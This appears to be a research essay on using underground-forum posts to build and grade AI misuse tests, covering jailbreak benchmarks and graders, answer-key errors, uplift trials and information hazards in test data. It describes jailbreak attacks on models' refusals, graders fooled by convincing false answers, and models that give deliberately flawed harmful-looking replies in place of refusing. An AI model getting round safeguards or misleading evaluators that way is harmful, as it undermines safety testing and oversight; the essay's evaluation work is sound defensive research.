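Forum posts have several advantages over other evidence. Unlike answers to interviews and surveys, they aren't shaped by a researcher's questions. They are dated, so researchers can compare what people said before and after a new model's release. There are also enough of them to show whether a striking news story was typical. Laboratory tests can't show what is typical. As Hughes and colleagues point out, what experienced researchers manage in a well-equipped laboratory may be beyond most criminals or not be worth the trouble when an old script works.

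However, forums show what members say rather than what they do, and the evidence comes late. The first version of that study ended in December 2025, one month before members began using Claude on a large scale. Someone testing a new model needs to know what it will let criminals do next year, and threads about older models can't establish that.

Forums also miss some of the most important attackers. State-backed hackers have little need to ask strangers for advice. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used its chatbots and agents in attacks, and a search of forums would be unlikely to reveal such a campaign. Lone offenders may also be getting harder to see, since beginners can now ask a chatbot the questions they would once have posted on a forum. Hughes and colleagues found that members still valued the company of other people, which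 should slow this shift, but forums could become less informative about beginners as models become more helpful to them.

This evidence is strong enough to help a tester choose tasks. A test of how models help ordinary offenders should include romance scams, social media bots, spam websites and fake nude images, because a test that contained only malware would miss most of what these people are doing. The evidence also suggests that a tester should consider someone with moderate skill who asks for help with one routine step at a time, as well as the complete beginner who asks for a finished virus. The tester would learn very little about how a model responds to the more skilled person from a refusal test made up of openly criminal requests.

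If most jailbreak prompts stop working within a week, a tester learns more about safeguards by repeating a test over several weeks than by showing once that a jailbreak is possible. Hughes and colleagues suggest another measure, the price people charge for making fake nude images, which should rise if safeguards are making the work harder.

However, forum evidence can't justify dropping a test. If nobody on a forum is discussing a capability, the models may lack it, or the people who use it may be elsewhere or keeping quiet. Forum evidence also can't show that a model is safe to release or how many criminals use one. An AI company's records of misuse on its own service are likely to be more informative about state-backed attackers. These studies looked at cybercrime and fraud, so they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone is seeking a model's help with chemical or biological weapons.

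## Can a forum post serve as a test question or a correct answer?

A forum post can make a good test question, usually after some editing. It makes a much less reliable answer key, because forum members can post whatever they like.

### What real posts offer

A tester who has never dodged a fare might write "Explain how to ride a tram without a valid ticket". The forum member in the earlier example wrote "do they even check tickets after midnight??" His version is shorter, doesn't mention breaking a rule, and assumes readers know which trams he means. A model might refuse the tester's version and answer the forum member's. Real posts may mention what the writer has already tried and where he got stuck, which helps a tester decide how much an imaginary user should know.

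A forum post can supply a test question that a tester who didn't know the slang could not have written. Jin and colleagues found darknet sellers naming MDMA pills after the fashion and car brands whose logos the pills carried. They hid the word "MDMA" in the title of one advertisement and had two language models predict the missing word. Suggestions from DarkBERT, which they had trained on darknet pages, included "pills" and "oxy". A similar model trained on Reddit discussions of drugs suggested "singer", "sculptor" and "driver", because the word before the gap was "Dutch", which often comes before a profession on ordinary web pages. The test used only one title and two small, old models, so it doesn't show that a current chatbot would make the same mistake.

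The subjects people discuss also vary by language, even within one forum. *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) examines 156,348 threads from an invitation-only forum where members write in Russian and English. At most 30% of posters wrote in both languages. Software sorted the titles and opening posts into 1,667 Russian topics and 658 English ones. 306 Russian topics had no English counterpart and 127 English topics had no Russian one, a little under a fifth in each case. For instance, instructions for getting past a computer's start-up password appeared in Russian, while the only English thread about it was a request for help. Russian speakers also shared advice on how to behave when the Russian police question them.

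These counts overstate the difference in criminal knowledge, because some single-language topics were lists of television series and bands, and some of the English ones were leftover code. The study also covers only one forum. Still, a tester who read only the English half would have missed the password guide and might have concluded that members didn't know how to do this.

Translating a Russian post for an English test is also a problem, because it changes the language but leaves the request in its Russian setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test with 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, varies language and setting separately. Its requests are in English or Korean and are set in the United States or Korea. If a model is less safe on one version, the tester can see whether the language or the setting made the difference.

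### What the tester has to edit

A post often makes little sense outside its thread, because the details may be in an earlier reply or in an image that the archive didn't save. Question sets written by language models can have the same fault. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that an earlier set from Shen and colleagues includes "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms. Nobody can grade an answer to such a question, so the tester has to restore the missing details or drop the question.

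One post may also serve several purposes. Its author might ask for a guide, advertise something and complain about a moderator in the same paragraph. If a model helps with one part and refuses another, the marker can't record a simple yes or no. The tester therefore has to split the post into single requests, which is tricky to do with software. Mischinger and colleagues split posts at line breaks to separate the two languages, which sometimes cut a sentence in half.

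Specialists don't always read a thread the same way either. Jin and colleagues had two researchers from a threat-intelligence company use written guidelines to label 150 threads from a hacking forum as noteworthy or not. Their agreement was 0.704, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but they still disagreed about some threads despite the guidelines. They were judging how important the threads were, and it may be easier to agree on what a thread means.

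Posts can also be out of date. The Russian-English forum's archive goes back to 2005, so a post might name a program that nobody has used for ten years. A model that doesn't recognise the name may only lack some trivia, so its confused answer is weak evidence of how safe it is. Misspellings are less of a problem, because a tester can run both the original and a corrected version and compare the responses.

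### Requests with only a harmful use

In a refusal test, the tester has to know that the model should refuse. The question "When do the tram inspectors finish work?" could come from a fare-dodger or from an inspector's husband, so a model does nothing wrong by answering it.

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports this fault in several older tests, including Souly and colleagues' set of 313 questions. One of those questions asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", the request is one that any AI developer would allow, yet the answer would be about as useful to someone who wanted to spread hatred. When a test contains many such questions, a jailbreak prompt that only makes requests sound innocent looks more powerful than it is.

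ClearHarm, a test set from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, contains 179 requests that a model should refuse however the user phrases them. The requests cover chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code. None came from a forum. The researchers had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose the categories and write the requests, and told it to avoid anything with a legitimate use. They report that many jailbreak prompts that had looked very effective on older test sets were much less effective on ClearHarm, but their announcement gives no figures.

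Few forum posts would meet this standard, since many of the threads that Hoheisel and colleagues classified were grey rather than openly criminal. Keeping only unmistakably harmful requests makes a refusal test fair, but it excludes much of what criminals ask for.

The grey posts are more useful in a capability test, where nobody has to decide whether the model should have refused. They can also be used in pairs in a refusal test. *ROK-FORTRESS* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has similar keywords. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the vocabulary, and one that answers both may not be distinguishing between them.

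### Why a guide may be a bad answer

A forum guide can be wrong even when its author is sincere. Someone who rode the trams free for a month might credit his five steps when the real reason was that the inspectors were on strike. He might also leave out steps that seemed obvious to him, or hold one back to sell. Other authors aren't sincere, and earlier evidence about criminal AI products shows that sellers can deliver something very different from what they advertise.

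Some guides are dangerous to the person who follows them. Bad instructions for mixing chemicals can injure the reader, and a link to a hacking tool may infect the reader's computer. An answer key copied from such a guide would reward a model for repeating the dangerous step and penalize it for leaving the step out.

Replies to a forum post may correct it. Mischinger and colleagues analysed only titles and opening posts, which is reasonable for finding out what a thread is about. A tester who collected answers this way would miss, for example, a reply in which another user reports that one of the steps doesn't work.

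Incomplete reference answers matter as much as false ones, because they make correct responses look wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined how 624 answers to general-knowledge questions were marked against reference answers. The marking was too lenient on five and too strict on 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. Jin and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked drug slang suggested by language models against an existing list, which came mainly from the open web and didn't include "Tesla" or "Champagne". Of each model's top 50 suggestions, 42% from a version of DarkBERT matched the list, compared with 52% from the Reddit-trained model. The researchers blame the list for DarkBERT's lower figure. They are probably partly right, but they didn't correct the list and recount.

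A better marker won't fix a bad answer key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of inexpensive AI models answer 24 examination questions and then mark the answers. The choice of marker explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and nearly all of the marking rubric's effect came from the official answer. Inexpensive markers are therefore good enough when the answer key is sound, but when it is wrong, every marker will repeat its mistakes.

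### When a fifth of the answer key is wrong

Suppose a test has 100 questions and takes its answer key from a forum that is wrong on 20 of them. Model A answers every question correctly, while model B has memorised the forum's answers and repeats them. Under this key, model A scores 80 and model B scores 100. After an expert corrects the 20 errors, model A scores 100 and model B scores 80, although neither model has changed its answers.

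| Answer key | Model A, always correct | Model B, repeats the forum |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's answers | 80 | 100 |
| Expert corrects 10 of the 20 errors | 90 | 90 |
| Expert corrects all 20 errors | 100 | 80 |
| Expert deletes the 20 faulty questions | 80 out of 80 | 80 out of 80 |

Using a forum's answers as the answer key can make the more dangerous model look less capable. If a fifth of the forum's answers are wrong, model A answers every question correctly, and model B repeats the forum's errors, then B scores 100% and A scores 80%, even though A would give a criminal more reliable help. If an expert corrects half the errors in the key, the models tie at 90%. Deleting the faulty questions also produces a tie, because the models differ only on those questions.

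The expert may not need to check all 100 answers with equal care. Model A's answers differ from the forum's on exactly the 20 that are wrong, so the expert could start with the questions where a strong model's answer differs from the answer key. This method fails if the only model available is model B, whose answers always match the forum's. It would also miss any errors shared by the forum and model A, though there are none in this example.

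Another warning sign is when several good models all stop improving well below full marks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites Justen's observation that this has happened on several biology tests, which suggested errors in the tests' own data. In the invented example, truthful models would get stuck at 80, but a tester who saw model B reach 100 might conclude that the answer key was fine.

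Correcting a forum's answers requires a qualified person and creates a more dangerous document than the original. The tester should report who made the corrections. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already sets a similar standard for tests in which people mark the responses. Reports must state the markers' specific qualifications and, for full credit, give the number of markers and explain how the testers recruited them.

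### Marking answers that only sound right

Many tests of jailbreak prompts have no answer key at all. The early ones often counted any response without a refusal as a success, and so gave full credit to rambling nonsense. Souly and colleagues tried to fix this in 2024 with StrongREJECT, which combines their questions with an automatic marker. An AI model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

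score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. A tram guide with the top rating for being specific and 4 out of 5 for being convincing would score (1 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.88.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT and a simple search for refusal phrases with the judgement of five people from a data-labelling company on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01. They also ran 37 jailbreak methods on a model without safety training, so refusals couldn't affect the result. The methods that did most to overcome other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse. A refusal test can therefore exaggerate how much useful help a jailbreak prompt gets out of a model.

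But the formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. The tram guide scores 0.88 even if the ticket machines in it don't exist. The marker's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, contain no reference answer and call for the higher rating in cases of doubt. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so the facts could be checked, but the automatic marker doesn't check them.

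Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested how graders score answers that are convincing but false. They used 154 responses from an experiment in which models, instead of refusing, gave answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate mistakes. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. Four other graders, including two that could search the web, counted between 57% and 82%. Nobody checked each response to confirm that it was false, so some may have been accurate by accident, but probably too few to justify these counts.

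The researchers' own method, SEAV, divides a response into steps, searches online for evidence about each one and checks whether their order makes sense. It still accepted 42.2% of the false answers, and 18.2% when they ran it with a different AI model. That is a large difference on the question they cared about most, though they describe their results as stable across the models they tried. SEAV also accepts some instructions that are too vague to follow, such as "tighten until secure".

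Graders can also miss steps that are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues took 137 harmless how-to guides from wikiHow and shuffled them so that at least one step came too early. StrongREJECT's verdict changed on only 1.5% of the guides it had originally passed, compared with 61% for SEAV. A guide that says to leave a tram before boarding it is useless, and forum guides would be just as easy to scramble.

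Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to check samples of responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51%, 35% and 22% of the samples from three datasets, and none from the fourth. No independent expert decided whether SEAV or the original labels were right, but the disagreements are large enough to make a reported success rate hard to interpret as a measure of useful help.

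StrongREJECT did much better in other comparisons. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six automatic markers on two sets of responses that people had labelled. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2%. But JADES had also accepted 79.2% of the deliberately false answers that Wu and colleagues collected. These results are compatible because ordinary responses include many obvious failures, which a marker can label correctly without being able to spot a skilful lie. Human labellers who aren't specialists may miss such lies too.

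Later work still relies on this kind of scoring. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed over 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models. Half of each model's harmfulness score is its StrongREJECT score, and the other half is how often an AI judge found its output more harmful than another model's. The two halves have a correlation of only 0.41, so they seem to measure rather different things. A separate diversity score covers the variety of words, sentences and topics, which helps show what kinds of harmful content each model tends to produce. The researchers suggest that leading models hold "increasingly dangerous knowledge", but these scores can't establish that because neither half of the harmfulness score checks facts. The link between harmfulness and general ability was also not statistically significant, although the link with diversity was.

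Marking seems to be more reliable when each question has its own criteria. *GuidedBench* (2025) provides guidelines for what a harmful answer to each question would contain, so that answers that give only general advice or misunderstand the request don't earn points. Wu and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between markers by at least 76%. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic marking in law, similarly found that writing a rubric for the specific task improved markers' agreement with people more than anything else did.

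A marker with good criteria may still apply them badly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI markers with experts on mathematics and found that a marker sometimes identified a student's key error but still gave too many points. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an AI marker that had the criteria and the correct analysis for a Polish legal examination. The marker put the best and worst AI-written papers five points apart, whereas the human committee found a gap of 29 points.

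*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports the most relevant comparison with experts, though it is small. Chemical weapons experts judged 120 pairs of responses, and rubric marks agreed with their preferences 75% of the time, barely better than always choosing the longer response (72%). A method of comparing responses reached 88%. A tester who uses a rubric should therefore have experts mark a sample, and report how often a crude rule like "longer is better" agrees with them.

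### Guides that the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. Material from criminal sites can easily end up in that data. Most underground forums are on the open web, and people can copy darknet guides there. Whole sites also get duplicated. RaidForums, the hacking forum where Jin and colleagues collected threads, had a mirror and a follow-up site. An AI company could therefore train a model on a darknet guide without visiting the darknet, and outsiders usually can't check whether the guide was in the training data.

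A correct answer can still be harmful when contamination has let the model memorise it from its training data. A model that recites a working guide to dodging tram fares helps a fare-dodger as much as one that works out the method itself. But the tester can't infer from a memorised answer how the model would handle a problem that nobody has posted about. Rewording the question won't show this, because the memorised answer still fits. The tester has to change the problem, perhaps by inventing a tram network with different ticket machines, and then write a new correct answer.

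The forum's mistakes can help detect contamination. In the invented example, the expert could keep a list of the 20 wrong answers after correcting them, and the tester could count how many each model repeats. Model A repeats none and model B repeats all 20. A real model might repeat a popular myth because it appears all over the web, so strange and specific errors are better evidence. If a model gives the same wrong tram line number as the forum guide, it has probably seen that guide or a copy.

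Copies of a faulty guide can also mislead the marker. A method like SEAV searches for online evidence for each step, so if the guide is on 50 websites, the search may find another copy, and the marker would then accept the mistake as confirmed. An expert who checks a forum's answer with a quick search could be fooled in the same way. The check should therefore use a source independent of the forum, such as the tram company's own manual or a test on the actual machine.

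## How much does a model add to what is already posted?

How much a model adds depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what people could achieve without it. Suppose 10% of would-be fare-dodgers manage a free ride using the open web, 25% manage it when they can also read underground forums, and 30% manage it once they have the model too. Suppose the model also knows everything useful on the forums, so people who have it reach 30% with or without them. The uplift is then 20 percentage points over the open web, but only 5 over the open web plus the forums. A journalist could truthfully report that the model triples the success rate, even if the company that made it truthfully describes the increase as a fifth.

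Both groups in the comparison need the same sources apart from the model. If one group has the model and the forums while the other has only the open web, the difference is still 20 points, but 15 of those points come from the forums.

Adding underground sources to the baseline can also make the uplift larger. Suppose the only good guide is in Russian slang that few of the fare-dodgers can read. A model that has never seen the guide can still translate it for them.

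| What the model can do | Sources both groups have | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what is on the forums | Open web | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Repeat what is on the forums | Open web and forums | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| Translate the guide | Open web | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Translate the guide | Open web and forums | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

A tester who left the forums out of a test would overstate the danger of a model that replaces them and miss almost all of the danger of a model that makes the forums easier to use.

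People also use the word "uplift" for other things. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe 120 "uplift indicator" questions about biology. The model answered 78 of them directly, and experts rated those answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy on average. The account describes no comparison group working without the model, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than how much it helps people. Krishna and colleagues' later report on Nova 2.0 Lite uses "uplift" for the model's improvement over older Nova models on hacking exercises. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

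### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should be what the person in the threat model would find, understand and trust in the time he has, which may be far less than everything that exists. For a bored teenager, this is probably whatever an ordinary search engine returns. A regular on an open forum also has its guides, other members who will answer his questions, and the ready-made tools that many low-skilled criminals prefer. A professional fraudster might hire a specialist. The same model could therefore give the teenager a large uplift and the fraudster almost none.

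*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the procedure in an uplift study should represent one that somebody would use under a reasonable threat model. The sources in the study should also represent those that such a person would use.

A tester who includes a forum shouldn't give everyone its best guide. A real reader has to find that guide among jokes, advertisements and old advice, and may choose a bad one instead. If the tester gives people a copy that an expert has corrected, the baseline will be too strong and the model's uplift will probably look too small.

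The date of the baseline also matters. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, some studies try to keep AI out of the baseline by limiting the comparison group to something like "2023 level online resources", a phrase it takes from Anthropic. This is hard because search engines now include AI, websites publish AI-written text, and participants can ask a chatbot at home.

Comparing a model against a baseline from 2023 measures what AI adds in total. A company deciding whether to release one more model might reasonably prefer a baseline that includes the models people can already use, but that baseline hides gradual change. If ten models in a row each add 2 points, every company can report a trivial uplift even though the total reaches 20 points.

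### Ten minutes with Google

Testers can get a rough idea of what is already available without recruiting anyone. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compiled 510 harmful requests for testing models, and wanted a good share of them to be requests where a model could help more than a search engine. To check this, one of the researchers took 20 requests at random from each of three sets and looked for answers on Google for ten minutes. (This was probably ten minutes per request, but the wording could also mean ten minutes per set.)

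The search succeeded for 55% of the requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct and 50% of those from AdvBench. It failed for all 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with background information, such as a profile of an invented person for whom the model should write a misleading email.

These figures are very rough. With only 20 requests, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. One person did all the searching, and a more skilled or patient searcher might have found more. The check also used only Google, so it doesn't show what someone could find on the darknet or in a closed forum. A page that seems to answer a request may be wrong, so these percentages aren't the success rates that the uplift formula needs.

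The 0% also results largely from how the researchers designed the requests. Nobody has posted an email to an invented person, so nobody can find one. The facts that would go into the email might all be online, but the check only measures whether a finished answer exists. Mazeika and colleagues give a better example of this difference. It's fairly easy to find published methods for making an illegal drug, but much harder to find a comparison of them that accounts for the reader's circumstances.

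Mazeika and colleagues also found that jailbreak attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests than on their other types, so the models of the time were easier to misuse where a search engine helped least. But they counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what it was asked, even if the result didn't work, so the finding is about refusals rather than uplift.

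### Experiments with people

None of the human studies below reports giving its comparison group underground material. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the one that mentions the darknet, gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan an imaginary biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from 2023. No team could use the darknet, printed material or sources in other languages.

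Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference between the teams with a model and those without. This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because the comparison group had only four teams. The researchers thought differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. Forbidding the darknet may have made the models look more useful than they were, if they could replace the material there, or less useful, if they could have helped people understand that material.

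*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used safe materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests.

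Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three of the five tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative. One more success in the model group would almost have erased the difference. Because so few people had finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success, raised it a little, or more than doubled it.

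The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor summary of what the models could do.

Some of the other measurements look worse for safety. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A person who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given a year.

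### What the internet group could read

The comparison group in that trial had access to roughly the open web. They could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and YouTube. They could also read forums such as Reddit, but couldn't post, send messages or email anyone for advice. The researchers blocked known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Their list of permitted sources doesn't mention underground forums or the darknet.

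The ban on posting matters because forums where people answer questions were the closest thing to a chatbot before chatbots existed. The ban suits Hong and colleagues' threat model, a beginner working without outside help, but the uplift might be smaller for someone who can ask experienced strangers. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether forums or models help more with those steps, where contacts may matter more than written information.

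The models were also those of mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to the uplift from current ones.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done entirely on a computer. In the study, 57 beginners worked on questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People without models could use web searches and other sources. Access to several models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

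Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, or roughly 12 percentage points. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The effect is large, and on three of the four tests with expert scores, the beginners with models beat the experts, who had worked without AI.

The disagreement between the two studies isn't surprising, since a chatbot can answer questions about growing cells but can't do the physical lab work. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Neither result transfers easily to crimes like romance scams, where most of the work is writing messages, which a model can do directly.

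### "It's on the darknet anyway"

One might argue that a model does no harm by repeating a guide that is already on a darknet wiki, because anyone who wanted the guide could have read it there. Mouton and colleagues make a similar argument about the open internet. Some of the models' answers worried them, but the answers mostly mirrored what was readily available online, which they took as a sign that the models didn't add much risk.

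The argument holds for someone who already has the guide, understands it and knows that it's right. It is much weaker for everyone else, because a model can help with several problems that posting the guide doesn't solve.

The most obvious thing a model could add is help finding the material. Onion sites come and go, the Hidden Wiki exists in several copies, and tutorials were a tiny share of the forum posts that Caines and colleagues labelled. One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much finding a document can matter. They gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. The group without models scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534, which the researchers consider a statistical tie. They suspect that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise.

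This was only one task, though. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help and weren't given the paper themselves. The result is some evidence that a model adds less once a person has the right document, but I wouldn't rely heavily on it.

The evidence that models help people choose between the guides they find is weaker. In the laboratory trial's cloning task, the group with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group. But the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

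A model might also correct a guide's mistakes, which would matter a great deal on forums, where mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of answers with a major error correction by 37 percentage points, and suggest that error correction may explain the gains better than information gathering does. The interval around that estimate runs from about 6 to 67 points, and AI models counted the corrections. That explanation also fits poorly with the task where everyone had the paper, since a model good at correcting errors should still have helped there.

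HarmBench's contextual requests were meant to capture help such as adapting a guide. If a guide describes the trams in Vienna and the reader lives in Prague, a model that works out which steps still apply has given him something that nobody posted. The 0% from the Google check shows that such answers are hard to find, but it doesn't show that a model's answers would be right.

A model may also help by explaining things. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 35% of participants with models rated explanations of concepts as the most useful help they got, and 12% chose error detection. People aren't necessarily good judges of how much a model helps. During the laboratory trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

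All these replies assume the model's help is accurate. A model that confidently repeats a forum's mistake, or adds a mistake to a working guide, could leave the reader worse off than if he had never asked.

### What would settle the argument

A direct test would compare four groups on a harmless task. One group would have the open web, and another would have the open web and a saved copy of a forum. The other two would match these groups but also have a model. If the "already available" argument is right, the model should barely improve performance for people who have the forum.

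Two more groups could start with the right guide, one group with a model and one without. If the model helped people who had to search the forum but not people who already had the guide, it was probably helping them find or choose the guide. If it helped both, the tester could investigate why by planting mistakes in the guide, or by changing the tram network so that some steps no longer worked.

But a realistic baseline can require a very large trial. A tester needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 in each. Even the Nova 2.0 Lite study, with nearly 800 participants in total, would have been too small to reliably detect the smaller rise.

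Testers can get more from a smaller trial by recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, and by reading the chat logs to see what the model contributed at each step. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such studies can't rely on traditional statistical significance and should combine quantitative results with what researchers observe. For the "already available" argument, the most useful observation would be whether people who got stuck on a step in a forum guide got past it after asking the model.

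## Can a test spread the dangerous text it is built from?

A test can spread dangerous text and also make it more useful to a criminal. A tester who collects forum guides, translates them and has an expert fix the mistakes ends up with a better guide than any forum member wrote. Testers can usually withhold the most dangerous parts, but this makes their work harder for other researchers to check.

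### What makes information hazardous

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) lists many types, a few of which fit test data well.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person may be able to work out. In the tram example, the five-step guide is a data hazard, and the fact that the depot's ticket machine accepts expired tickets is an idea hazard. A test question can reveal an idea even if nobody sees the answer key, because anyone who reads "Why does the depot's machine accept expired tickets?" learns that the machine accepts them.

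An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that finding an effective one takes a lot of searching, and anything that narrows the search helps an attacker. Bostrom therefore thinks it's a mistake to assume that discussing a public idea can't do further harm. His point also applies to the argument that material on a darknet wiki is "out there anyway". A tester who ranks fifty public guides by how well they work has created information that is useful to an attacker, even if he has copied none of their text.

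A list of a forum's mistakes, which a tester might keep to detect contamination, is sensitive too. Information hazards involve only true information, but an accurate statement that step three of a guide is wrong is true information, and it helps the guide's reader.

Secrecy can also backfire by drawing attention to what is withheld. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a tester who announces that he has withheld twelve questions about the depot's ticket machine shows fare-dodgers where to look.

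Bostrom deliberately doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. His catalogue can therefore help people notice risks, but it can't show that a particular dataset is too dangerous to publish. There is no well-known case of a criminal learning a method from a safety evaluation, though such a case would be hard to detect.

### Why the tester's copy can be worse than the original

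If each step of a five-step guide has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole guide has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. An expert's corrections raise that chance to nearly 100%, roughly tripling it, even though four of the five steps were probably right already.

The reader also has more reason to trust the corrected version, especially if the tester reports the expert's qualifications, as good practice requires.

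Collecting guides in one place saves readers the trouble of finding them, which may be a large part of the work. Translating a guide makes it available to people who couldn't read the original. Even a marking rubric can spread some of the dangerous content, because a rubric that awards a point for each necessary step summarizes the guide and leaves out its jokes, boasts and advertisements.

Copying a guide into a test adds very little danger if the guide is already correct, in English and at the top of a Google search. The added danger depends on how much the tester's version improves on the original, so a tester can't estimate it only by checking whether the original is public.

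### How the text gets out

The most obvious way a test can spread dangerous text is through the paper that describes it. Readers want examples, and striking examples are often dangerous. Access controls on a dataset don't cover text printed in the paper.

A public dataset spreads further because other researchers copy it, translate it and build it into larger collections. If the original tester later finds a dangerous passage and removes it, the passage stays in these copies, and many of their owners will never hear about the correction.

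Publishing links instead of text still creates an attention hazard, because the links show readers where to find the dangerous material. It also makes the test unstable, because pages change or disappear. Testers therefore have a reason to store the text as well, and their copy may remain after the page's owner deletes the original.

Testers make some copies of the dangerous text by accident. A test with 100 questions, 20 models and three runs per question produces 6,000 responses. If every prompt contains a forum guide, the log contains the guide 6,000 times. Marking software that sends the answer key with each response may also record the key 6,000 times. A tester might restrict access to the dataset but forget the logs, which could be on a shared drive or in a backup.

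Translators, expert reviewers and data-labelling contractors may also need to read the material, and any of them could keep a copy or send it to the wrong person. Giving each person only the material their job requires would reduce this risk. Someone who checks whether a model refused, for example, doesn't need the answer key.

Testers often use another company's AI model to grade the responses, which sends the text to that company. The terms of service determine whether the company keeps the text and whether its staff can read it. This matters little for a page anyone can find through Google, but more for a corrected guide that exists nowhere else.

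Finally, a public test may end up in the training data of later models. This would contaminate the test, and it could also do direct harm if the material is dangerous. A model that would otherwise repeat a forum's mistakes might learn the expert's corrections from the answer key and give them to anyone who got past its safeguards.

### Three releases

Three published datasets differ in how much they release. HarmBench is mostly open, HarmURLBench is gated, and HarmProfile publishes its analysis but withholds the most dangerous outputs.

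HarmBench has 100 contextual requests, which come with background passages, some of them technical. Mazeika and colleagues report that several of them designed the requests by hand, guided by a summary of AI companies' usage policies. They don't give a source for the technical passages when describing this process, so it's unclear whether they wrote the passages themselves or adapted published work. Nothing in their description suggests that they used an underground forum.

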